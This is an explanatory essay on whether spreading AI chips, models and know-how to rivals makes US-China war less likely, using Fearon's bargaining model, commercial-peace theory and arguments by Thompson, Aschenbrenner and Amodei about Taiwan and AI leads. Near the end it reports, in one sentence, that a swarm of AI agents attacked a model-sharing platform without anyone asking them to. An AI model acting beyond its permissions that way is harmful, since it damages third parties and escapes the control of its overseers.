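# AI Diffusion, Globalisation and War: Does Sharing a Technology Make Great-Power Conflict Less Likely?

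## What it means to share AI, and why states go to war

AI diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence from the countries that lead in it to others, including the chips, the models, the skill to build them and their everyday use. Some people argue that if AI spread even to rivals, it would make a great-power war less likely, meaning direct, large-scale fighting between the most powerful states of their time. They draw on an older argument, which holds that states that trade heavily with each other have a lot to lose by fighting, so the growth of trade and investment across borders (globalisation) partly explains the long peace between the great powers after 1945. If trade in goods such as oil and cars helped keep that peace, trade in AI might help too.

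Whether it could depends on what a country hands over, on who receives it, and on why states fight in the first place.

### What a country can hand over

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort ways of sharing AI by stage of production: the resources that go into building AI, access to the finished systems, and the money the systems earn. These categories are a little too coarse for questions of war, because a government worried about a rival wants to know whether the rival will have something it can keep and use after relations break down. Applying that test splits the three categories into five.

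The first way to share AI is to sell chips. Advanced processors supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Buyers keep the chips they have bought, but chips age, and buyers who want the next generation have to return to the seller. Software adds to this dependence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the chip designer Nvidia has spent nearly two decades refining its programming platform, CUDA, so that engineers who have learned it are reluctant to work on anything else.

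A country can also let foreigners use a model over the internet while the model stays on its owner's servers. Users send requests and get answers through an app or a programming interface (an API) that lets other software send the requests. The owner can watch what users do and cut any of them off immediately.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, cannot recall them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model privately, alter it and keep it for good. Most of China's AI companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

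Know-how, which includes training methods, algorithms and the people who understand them, is equally hard to take back. The last thing that can be shared is income, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies, or payments from an international fund. Income doesn't directly give the recipient any AI capability, though the recipient could use it to buy some.

Much diffusion happens without anyone deciding to share. 80,000 Hours reports that smugglers have put a made-up brand name on high-end Nvidia chips, and Chinese laboratories train their models on millions of answers collected from stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. Such leaks affect the balance of power as much as deliberate sharing would. They do much less to support a peace based on mutual gain, because an American company earns little or nothing when its model is copied and so would lose little if a war ended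 the copying.

### Who receives it

Sharing AI is easiest among allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an American-led partnership that would buy the best chips, perhaps exclusively, and train a leading model on them. The partnership could then sell or transfer the used chips to licensed bodies in participating states. Those bodies could also adapt the model for particular purposes and offer access to it in their own countries.

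Sharing AI with third countries usually comes with conditions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. Countries could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The proposal is explicitly speculative, but governments have already taken smaller steps. Dennis and colleagues cite an American pledge of $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries, and a Chinese governance initiative that names "shared benefits" as a basic principle.

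Proposals to share AI with the main rival are rarer and more hedged. Dennis and colleagues raise the idea that, if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive American dominance. They add that such a programme would face greater political and security obstacles than any other kind.

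Ordinary commerce has gone further than the proposals. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) recounts that the United States moved to case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in January 2026 and later cleared sales to around ten Chinese companies. But a rival can refuse what the leader offers, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips to protect China's own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. It had earlier barred its big technology firms from buying any Nvidia chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* interprets this as a sign that China had advanced far enough to end its dependence on American designs.

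Distinguishing these recipients matters because sharing AI with allies may widen the gap between their bloc and the rival. Dennis and colleagues note that Washington may see benefit sharing as a way to assemble a coalition that keeps AI resources out of adversaries' hands, which is close to the reverse of the policy examined here. A successful programme for allies, or for Kenya or Brazil, would therefore provide little evidence about whether AI diffusion prevents great-power war. That depends mainly on what happens when the technology reaches the rival.

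### Who makes the chips

Chips are the form of sharing that governments can most easily control, because so few companies can make them. The leading designer of advanced AI chips is Nvidia, an American company that owns no factory that can make them. It sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon. According to Lawfare, virtually all of the advanced chips behind the leading AI models come from Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, builds them.

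Pham and Scholten explain that ASML buys its light sources and optics from two German firms, TRUMPF and Zeiss, while the design software is mostly American and the specialty chemicals come from Japan. Several links in this supply chain are chokepoints, where one firm or country controls an input that nobody else can replace soon, so no government can decide alone how far chips will spread. Washington has had to get Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to cooperate with its export controls (limits on selling goods, software or services abroad), and a policy of sharing the machinery would need cooperation from much the same countries.

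As of December 2026, the United States leads China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap may be growing to nine. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones.

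### Why states fight when fighting is wasteful

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that explaining a war means identifying what stopped the two governments from finding a settlement beforehand. War kills people and costs money, so both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever settlement the war ends in. This is true even if the winner thinks the war was well worth fighting. The explanation most people give first, that somebody expected to gain from the war, is therefore not enough.

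Several familiar explanations fail this test. The absence of a world government, which scholars often cite to explain war, only makes violence possible. It does not explain why two states would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. The rise of one state and the decline of another is not a sufficient explanation either, because the rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak and could offer concessions to avoid it.

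In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything otherwise. The whole prize is worth 1, and on the same scale, fighting costs A c<sub>A</sub> and B c<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Both prefer peace to war under any split that gives A more than p − c<sub>A</sub> and less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. That interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the combined cost of the war, so as long as war costs something, there is a split that both states prefer to fighting.

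The result needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it exactly. Second, leaders must either prefer half the prize for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, or be indifferent between the two. Third, the prize must be divisible. Fearon thinks none of these is especially demanding, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception to the second.

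Suppose the prize is worth 100, A would have a 60% chance of winning, and war would destroy resources worth 10 to each side. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will let A have anything up to 70. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than fighting for both of them.

If the two countries trade, and war would also destroy trade worth 5 to each, A's value for war drops to 45 and B's to 25. The range therefore widens to 45–75.

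Both governments prefer a range of settlements to war, with or without trade. If they knew all these numbers and trusted each other to keep an agreement, they would settle without trade, even if war cost each of them only 1. Trade adds room for error, which matters when one side has misjudged something.

### How bargaining breaks down

The most common misjudgement is about who would win. If A still puts its chance of winning at 60% but B puts its own at 65%, at least one of them is wrong. Without trade, A still insists on at least 50, while B now values war at 65 − 10 = 55 and will concede no more than 45, so no split satisfies both. With the trade, A will accept 45 and B will concede up to 50, so a narrow range of deals reappears and the trade may have kept the peace. But if B's confidence rises to 75%, B will concede only 40, and the trade is no longer enough. In general, a deal is possible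 only if the sum of the two sides' estimates of victory, minus 100, is smaller than the combined cost of war.

Fearon also explains why the two sides can't simply tell each other what they know, which is the part of his argument that people most often leave out. Each state knows things the other does not about its weapons, its plans and its willingness to fight, and each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can take the other's word. This is the problem of private information, and it depends on the incentive to bluff as much as on the ignorance. Advanced AI could make it worse. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on what very rapid AI progress would do to the nuclear peace, points out that a state with a secret technological edge may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its rival the chance to learn and respond.

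Even so, private information does not make any particular war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that when they hold, whether fighting breaks out is largely a matter of chance. If that is right, greater expected losses from war can make fighting less likely across many disputes and still fail to prevent it in the most important one.

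The other main reason bargaining fails is the commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but one will later be able to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, is an example. Fearon stresses that a state's growing power can lead to war only if that state cannot commit now to how it will act once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both mechanisms to a contest over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and puts more weight on commitment.

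Fearon also allows for a third cause of war, a prize that cannot be divided. He gives the example of the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but nobody would have accepted this. He doubts that this cause is common. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, which leaves only two causes.

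The account treats each state as a single, rational actor, which limits what anyone should conclude from it. Fearon thinks it very important in practice that leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, but he sets the matter aside. This omission matters for trade, because the 5 points of lost commerce in the example restrain a government only to the extent that the people deciding on war feel the loss.

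### Shared stake and shared strength

In this framework, sharing AI can reduce the risk of war through a shared stake or through shared strength. A shared stake raises the costs of fighting, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, by giving both countries something valuable that war would destroy. Shared strength keeps the odds of victory, p, from swinging towards one side by ensuring that neither country gets far ahead.

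Most forms of sharing give the recipient mainly a stake in peace or mainly added strength. Internet access and income create a stake but add little strength, since the owner can withdraw them on the day war breaks out. Published weights and know-how strengthen the recipient without giving it a stake, because it keeps them even if it attacks. Chips do some of both, as those already in the data centre add strength while the next delivery is a stake.

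The stake argument is a version of the trade argument, and the example shows two weaknesses in it. First, one side may have more to lose. If B would lose trade worth 10 in a war and A would lose none, the range runs from 50 to 80. It is as wide as before, but all the extra room favours A, which can press B for more because B has more to lose. Second, the costs in Fearon's model are relative to the value of what is in dispute. If the prize rises from 100 to 1,000 while the cost of war stays at 10 each, the range shrinks from between 50% and 70% of the prize to between 59% and 61%. If leaders came to believe that AI would determine who dominates the century, the prize would be very large, and a given amount of trade would restrain them less.

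Shared strength has no close parallel in the usual case for trade. It addresses the fear that one state will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or coerce its rivals at little risk to itself. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, illustrates how such a lead might arise. Nuclear deterrence rests partly on submarines that nobody can find. If AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, somebody might be able to find them within a decade. The paper does not forecast that this will happen, and it lists as an open question whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations at all.

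In the model, a bargaining range remains even when one side has a decisive advantage. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and machines, notes that the cost of fighting falls as the gap in power becomes extreme. If A's chance of victory rises to 95% and its cost of war falls to 1, A will accept no less than 94 of the 100 at stake. B can still have peace, but on terms close to surrender, and a government that foresees those terms may prefer to fight while its odds are better. For this reason, *AI takeoff and nuclear war* calls for commitments to share the power that AI brings as well as the benefits. The essay argues that many people and institutions value power for its own sake and might not be satisfied with money.

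This second route has a difficulty that the first does not, because a leader that hands strength to a rival shifts the balance of power. In the original example, suppose A currently holds 65 of the 100, which is inside the range. If sharing lowers A's chance of victory from 60% to 50%, the range moves to between 40 and 60. B would now rather fight than leave A with 65, so A has to give something up to keep the peace. Dennis and colleagues raise a related worry that, in some models of AI competition, narrowing the gap can tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A leader can foresee these problems and may decide not to export its chips.

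## The case that shared technology keeps the peace

The case for selling AI chips to a rival grew out of an older claim about trade. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French philosopher Montesquieu wrote that peace is the natural effect of trade. He reasoned that two nations that trade come to need each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He did not think that commerce made people kind, and complained in the same chapter that where the commercial spirit rules, people expect payment even for small acts of humanity.

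In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that the spirit of commerce could not coexist with war and would sooner or later take hold of every people. Governments would then keep the peace for the sake of money, whatever their morals. His plan for peace also called for a federation of free states and for republics, in which the citizens who would bear the burdens of a war have to consent to it. He was wary of public debt because borrowing lets governments afford more wars.

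In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. The wealth of a modern country consisted largely of credit, contracts and working businesses, which a conqueror could not carry off. An army that looted the Bank of England would set off a financial panic that ruined banks and merchants in its own country. Angell thought war was a real danger as long as governments believed that victory brings profit, which is the illusion in the title, although many people now remember him as having declared war impossible. The outbreak of war in 1914 therefore does not refute him, though it does show that unprofitable wars can still happen.

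Angell's argument applies even if the two enemies barely trade with each other, because it depends only on there being wealth that an invader cannot take. The factories that make advanced chips may be a better example of such wealth than anything in Angell's day.

### How trade could restrain a government

Modern scholars have tried to explain exactly how trade would prevent a war. Most begin with the trade that a war would destroy. As in the earlier example, the prospect of losing it widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

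A government may not feel those losses itself, so other scholars look at the people who do. Exporters, investors and their employees lose money when relations worsen, and because they are often better organised than the general public, they can press the government to avoid confrontation. Such interests can have a large effect on policy. China is a large market for American makers of chipmaking equipment, and Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a February 2025 article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, blames that market for generous loopholes that have made the American ban on selling such equipment to China mostly a failure. But companies that lobby to protect their sales do not necessarily oppose a war, and some companies benefit from less trade. Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's, gains customers whenever either government keeps Nvidia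 out of China.

Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that trade and investment give governments a way to show resolve without fighting, which eases Fearon's problem of bluffing. Suppose B demands a concession, and A cannot tell whether B values it at 2 or at 20. If B then breaks off trade worth 5 to itself, A has good reason to think the value is 20, because a government that valued the concession at 2 would lose more than it could gain. A can now give way, or at least stop assuming that B will back down. Without the trade, B might have had to move troops to make the same point. Investors also sell when a leader makes threats, so a leader who keeps making them despite the economic losses becomes easier to believe.

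Cutting economic ties shows a government's resolve only if it hurts the government's own country and is hard to explain in any other way. When Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, it was also protecting its own chip industry, so Washington could infer little about Beijing's resolve. A government also cannot signal resolve in a crisis by cutting ties it already cut years before. Pham and Scholten similarly object that heavy export controls in peacetime leave a rival with less to lose when a crisis comes.

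### Why a costlier war can embolden a challenger

The political scientist James Morrow identified a flaw in the argument from cost in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* (1999). Trade makes both sides less willing to fight, but a challenger knows this about its target and may therefore demand more. We therefore cannot predict from costs alone whether trade will lead to more disputes or fewer.

The earlier example can show both effects. As before, 100 is at stake, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost A 10. Now suppose that A can simply seize a share and leave B to choose between accepting the loss and fighting. A does not know how costly B would find a war, and thinks that any figure from 0 to 40 is equally likely. If A seizes more, it gains more when B accepts, but B is also more likely to fight. A's best choice depends on the trade that war would destroy:

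| Trade lost in a war | Share A seizes | Chance that B fights | What A can expect on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 37.5% | 65.6 |
| 5 for each side | 75 | 25% | 67.5 |
| 10 for B, none for A | 80 | 25% | 72.5 |

In the first row, B keeps 25 if it accepts. War is worth 40 to B, minus its losses from fighting, so B fights only if those losses are below 15. A puts the chance of that at 15 in 40, or 37.5%.

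Once A has moved, trade makes war less likely, as the theory of commercial peace predicts. But trade also makes moving more attractive. If A already holds 66 of the 100, it does best not to move without trade, because it could expect only 65.6 from moving. With trade worth 5 to each side, it can expect 67.5, so it moves, and the risk of war rises from zero to one in four. If A holds only 60, it would have moved anyway, and trade lowers the risk. The overall effect depends on how many real disputes resemble each case, which theory cannot settle.

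The bottom row matters most for AI because two countries rarely depend equally on a technology. When only B would suffer from a break, A seizes more. Morrow thought trade might still reduce conflict by giving governments costly ways to signal, the mechanism that Gartzke and colleagues developed.

### Thompson's argument about Taiwan

Thompson, who has lived in Taipei off and on for more than two decades, applies the argument from cost to Taiwan, where the United States and China seem most likely to fight. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Some analysts call the protection the island gets from TSMC's factories its "silicon shield".

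The first premise is that China's need for TSMC's chips restrains it from attacking Taiwan. Other restraints have weakened, according to Stratechery. The military balance across the strait has shifted from Taiwan's favour to China's. The war in Ukraine has brought China closer to Russia, which can supply it with oil and food overland, while the United States has run down its stocks of weapons. But a war over Taiwan would endanger TSMC's factories, so China has a powerful reason to leave the island alone as long as it needs their chips.

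Thompson then argues that American controls are removing this reason. In 2018 Washington acted against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and in 2020 it barred Huawei from having chips made at TSMC. Thompson warned at the time that cutting China off could weaken the deterrent. Chinese companies have since learned to manage with AI models that need less computing power and with chips from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips on older Western machines.

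The United States still depends on Taiwan for chips. TSMC has a plant in Arizona, but Thompson's *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026) notes that it makes only a portion of the chips and has to send them back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. The United States also relies on Taiwan for the cheap, older chips used in cars and refrigerators. Thompson thinks that as China learns to make these older chips itself, it gains another reason to put TSMC out of action, because that would hurt the United States more than China.

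The last premise is that cutting China off from AI could give it a reason to move sooner. Until now, waiting has suited China, because its advantages in manufacturing and military strength grow every year. That would change if Beijing came to expect that the United States would develop AI that mattered on the battlefield while China was cut off. Thompson developed this point in *TSMC Risk*, replying to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson answered that, unlike America's nuclear monopoly in the few years after 1945, a monopoly on AI would rely on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy, even without an invasion. He argued that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC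 out of operation.

This last step involves what Fearon calls a commitment problem, because Beijing could not rely on an American promise not to exploit an overwhelming lead.

Thompson argues that the United States should let Chinese companies, including Huawei, buy Nvidia's best chips and have their own designs made at TSMC. He also wants it to close the loopholes in its ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so that SMIC and other Chinese factories fall behind. China could then buy as many advanced chips as it liked but would struggle to make them, so it would have to rely on Taiwan. Thompson expects Huawei to keep using SMIC, but for fewer chips and with less urgency.

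The rest of the plan would make the United States less reliant on Taiwan. Washington would subsidise factories for older chips and use public money and guaranteed orders to turn the American chipmaker Intel into a real alternative to TSMC. Thompson admits to finding some of these ideas distasteful and even dangerous.

The plan is more careful than a call for free trade, because open chip sales would give China a stake in Taiwan's safety and also make it harder for the United States to get far enough ahead to frighten Beijing. Its weakest point is the assumption that China would accept the dependence. Thompson reasons from what Huawei would choose if it could order from TSMC again, but Huawei does not make that choice alone. Beijing's instruction to hold off on the H200 suggests that it would rather put up with worse chips than rely on a supplier that has cut it off before. Tightening the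 equipment ban would give it another reason to do so, and Thompson concedes that the ban could push China to develop its own machines. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have its own working extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. The plan might therefore bring some years of restraint, after which China's need for TSMC could fade anyway.

The claim about China's best strategy also needs qualification. Missiles could stop TSMC from making new chips, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so an attack would slow the growth of an American lead without erasing it. It would also deprive China of the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes. The attack might come too late if the United States were already close to a decisive advantage, and Beijing would have little reason to take such a risk if the United States were still far from one. Thompson's scenario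 is most plausible in between, when the next few years of chip production would decide the outcome and Beijing knew it.

### Why nobody can seize the supply chain

Thompson worries about an attack meant to destroy TSMC. An invader might also hope to capture it, and the case that interdependence keeps the peace is stronger against that kind of attack.

Much modern trade takes place within supply chains that spread the making of one product across many countries. Until recently, such chains accounted for about two-thirds of all trade, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation. According to a summary by the American Academy in Berlin, the political scientist Etel Solingen argues that complex chains bind states in ways that older kinds of trade did not.

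Pham and Scholten explain why by comparing chips with raw materials. In the Second World War, Japan seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia. Russia's targets in Ukraine included gas, farmland and neon. A country can get resources like these by conquering the territory instead of buying them. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China could likewise reach the technological frontier by capturing it.

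But TSMC's factories would be of little use to an invader, because the foreign suppliers they depend on would presumably stop delivering. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call this a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. They prefer the term to a single "silicon shield" because no one company or country provides all the protection. Angell made a similar argument about credit rather than supply chains.

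Pham and Scholten think a country exporting $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is far less vulnerable than one exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel. If they are right, the total value of trade is a poor guide to the risk of war.

The journal article *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) tests the theory by examining which international crises escalated, out of all those on record. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether certain conditions were present in each case and then identifies the combinations that go with a given outcome. The article concludes that complex global supply chains make peace more likely on the whole, and that bringing production home can unintentionally harm peace.

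This supports the theory, but the test has two limits. Its method identifies combinations of conditions that tend to go with peace, but does not measure how much one more supply-chain link would reduce the risk of war. More importantly, because the study begins with crises, it cannot show whether dependence tempts challengers to start more of them, as Morrow feared it might. In the worked example, it would capture the fall in the risk of war from 37.5% to 25%, but not the fact that an A holding 66 left B alone until trade made a grab worthwhile.

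The theory also gives little reason to expect restraint from an attacker who only wants to deny the chips to somebody else. The interlocking supply chain makes that easier, because breaking one link stops all production. If this were China's aim, only its own need for the chips would hold it back. This is why Pham and Scholten, who reason quite differently from Thompson, share the worry about controls that lead China to learn to do without the chips.

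Pham and Scholten disagree with Thompson about the remedy. They want narrow controls on technologies with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They welcome new factories spread among allied countries but oppose rebuilding the entire supply chain inside the United States. They also concede that their argument assumes the risk of war over Taiwan is spread fairly evenly over time. Someone who thinks most of the danger lies in the next few years might reasonably prefer to keep the technological edge.

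### What Beijing and Nvidia argue

China's official case for sharing AI relies more on equality than on the benefits of trade. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt AI supply chains. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation.

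An October 2026 opinion article in the state-run newspaper Global Times connects this position more directly to the risk of conflict. Its author, who directs a research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a spiral. If the United States believes it is safe only while its lead is unchallengeable, it will treat any Chinese progress as a threat and try to stop it. China will respond by strengthening its own technology and defences, which Washington will see as a new threat and answer with more restrictions.

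The spiral is plausible even if nobody in Beijing or Washington wants a war. But the article's remedies resemble Cold War arms control more than commerce. The author proposes that the two countries report AI incidents to each other, test for AI agents that exceed their permissions, set up emergency communication channels and keep humans in control of critical systems. The United States could do all of this without selling China any chips. Beijing would also benefit from looser American controls whether or not they made war less likely, and it is willing to exploit its own chokepoints. Pham and Scholten note that in 2025 China extended its export controls on rare earth minerals to cover activity outside the country.

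In *Jensen Huang*, a long podcast interview, Patel pressed Nvidia's then chief executive on whether the United States should sell chips to China. Huang answered almost entirely in terms of markets and technological leadership, although Nvidia stands to profit from such sales and the argument from peace would support them. He said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that if Nvidia abandons them they will build their models for Chinese hardware. When those models spread to India, Africa and the Middle East, he argued, Chinese chips will spread with them. He wanted the United States to have the best chips first and in the greatest numbers, which would preserve its lead.

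Huang came closest to making an argument about peace when he said that turning China into an enemy was probably not the best way to create a safe world. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and agree on what nobody should use AI for, but he did not claim that selling chips would itself make war less likely.

Some of what Huang said counts against that claim. He insisted to Patel that China already had enough computing power to train dangerous models and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. If so, China would lose less in a war that cut off its imports. But Huang also said that developers find it very hard to leave a computing platform once they have built on it. This supports Thompson's argument, because it suggests that renewed sales could create lasting dependence.

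### How much the chips weigh in Beijing

Even if China did depend on TSMC, its leaders might care much more about Taiwan than about chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, points out in *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* that China's desire for unification is older than the semiconductor industry. Needing chips gives China a reason not to use force, but it doesn't change that desire. CFR expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, regardless of the economic fallout.

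Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, considers Taiwan's chip industry a weak motive for invasion, for much the same reasons as Pham and Scholten. It also considers the industry a weak deterrent, because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it thinks it could otherwise lose Taiwan for good. In the bargaining model, likewise, the costs of war matter only relative to the value of what is in dispute.

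When CFR reached its conclusion, China reportedly made only about 16% of the chips it needed and imported more than $400 billion worth. Reviving that dependence, as Thompson proposes, would therefore restore a restraint that CFR already thought unlikely to work as a shield.

Still, both think tanks stress the case in which chips matter least, where Beijing believes that it must act now or lose Taiwan forever. Without that pressure, Beijing can choose between attacking this year and waiting, and what it would lose by attacking should then count for more. A deterrent that delays a war for ten years, and then for another ten, would be worth having. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how heavily it weighs chips against unification, so the sceptics' view, like Thompson's, is an inference from China's stated aims and past behaviour.

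The sceptics also do little to answer Thompson's more alarming claim, that China might deliberately destroy TSMC to stop the United States from pulling further ahead in AI. They argue that China would gain little by capturing TSMC and might not be deterred by the prospect of losing it. But a leadership willing to accept enormous losses for Taiwan might also accept them to stop the United States. If so, its need for chips would not hold it back, and only the prospect of having comparable AI of its own would remove the motive.

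The chips also give the United States a large stake in keeping the peace. CFR estimates that a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would cost the world economy trillions of dollars and cause a depression, and that companies such as Apple and General Motors would struggle to produce anything. Pham and Scholten fear that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough chips at home. If Thompson's plan were fully carried out, the United States would make its own chips while China bought them from Taiwan. China would then have more to lose from a war over the island, but the United States would have less reason to fight in one.

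## The case that one side's lead keeps the peace

Thompson fears what China might do if the United States got far ahead in AI. Many people in American AI companies and in government think such a lead would keep the peace. In their view, selling AI to a rival arms it, and China is least likely to start a war it knows it would lose.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought that AI as capable as people might arrive around 2027 and soon improve itself into superintelligence. He argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it.

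Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. Superintelligent AI could do decades of military research in a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could give as large a military advantage as the coalition had.

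He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

The Gulf War shows that a country with a large lead can win a war with few losses, but it is poor evidence that a lead prevents war. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 although the United States was already far ahead, and it stayed there through months of warnings. China took a greater risk in October 1950, when it sent troops into Korea against a much better-equipped American-led army. China had no atomic bombs at the time, while the United States had hundreds. A weaker state may doubt that the stronger one will fight, or may think that giving way would be worse than a war with heavy losses.

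Stephen Biddle also disputed how much technology explains. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he pointed out that US Marines in older tanks suffered few losses too, and argued that advanced weapons were so devastating because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead would buy time. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months to make sure it could control its own AI, but a two-month lead would leave no room for such a pause. He doubts that a treaty could provide the time instead. The superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' head start in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win everything.

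Aschenbrenner expects the lead to keep the peace only once the United States has built it and nobody can hope to catch up. He expects the period before that to be one of the most unstable in history, with "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

### Amodei's case for controls and a slower pace

Thompson set out to answer a comparison from Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei wrote that companies should not sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He considers chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. China is several years behind in mass-producing the best ones, and he expects the critical period for AI to fall within those years.

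Amodei fears that a country without powerful AI would be as helpless against a country that had it as mice are against people. Drones and cyberdefences would be little help unless comparable AI directed them. On its own, this fear would be a reason for every great power, including China, to have such AI. Amodei rejects that conclusion because AI can help design its successor, so a balance might not last and an autocracy might end up ahead. He also thinks that even a stable balance would leave autocracies free to repress their own people, perhaps permanently. This concern has little to do with war between great powers, and someone could share it and still believe that parity would be more peaceful.

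In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Less naturally aligned countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

By September he was more worried about the speed of progress. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress in three steps: outside evaluators inside each AI company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In the same essay, he supported continued limits on chip sales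 to China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. But he also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

These positions are consistent if a country can use its lead to proceed more cautiously. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese laboratories' lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if they could not learn from American work. Stopping the copying might therefore give the United States a good deal more time for caution, though even 14 months is well short of the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

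Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 with proposals for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he asked Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres over the internet. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

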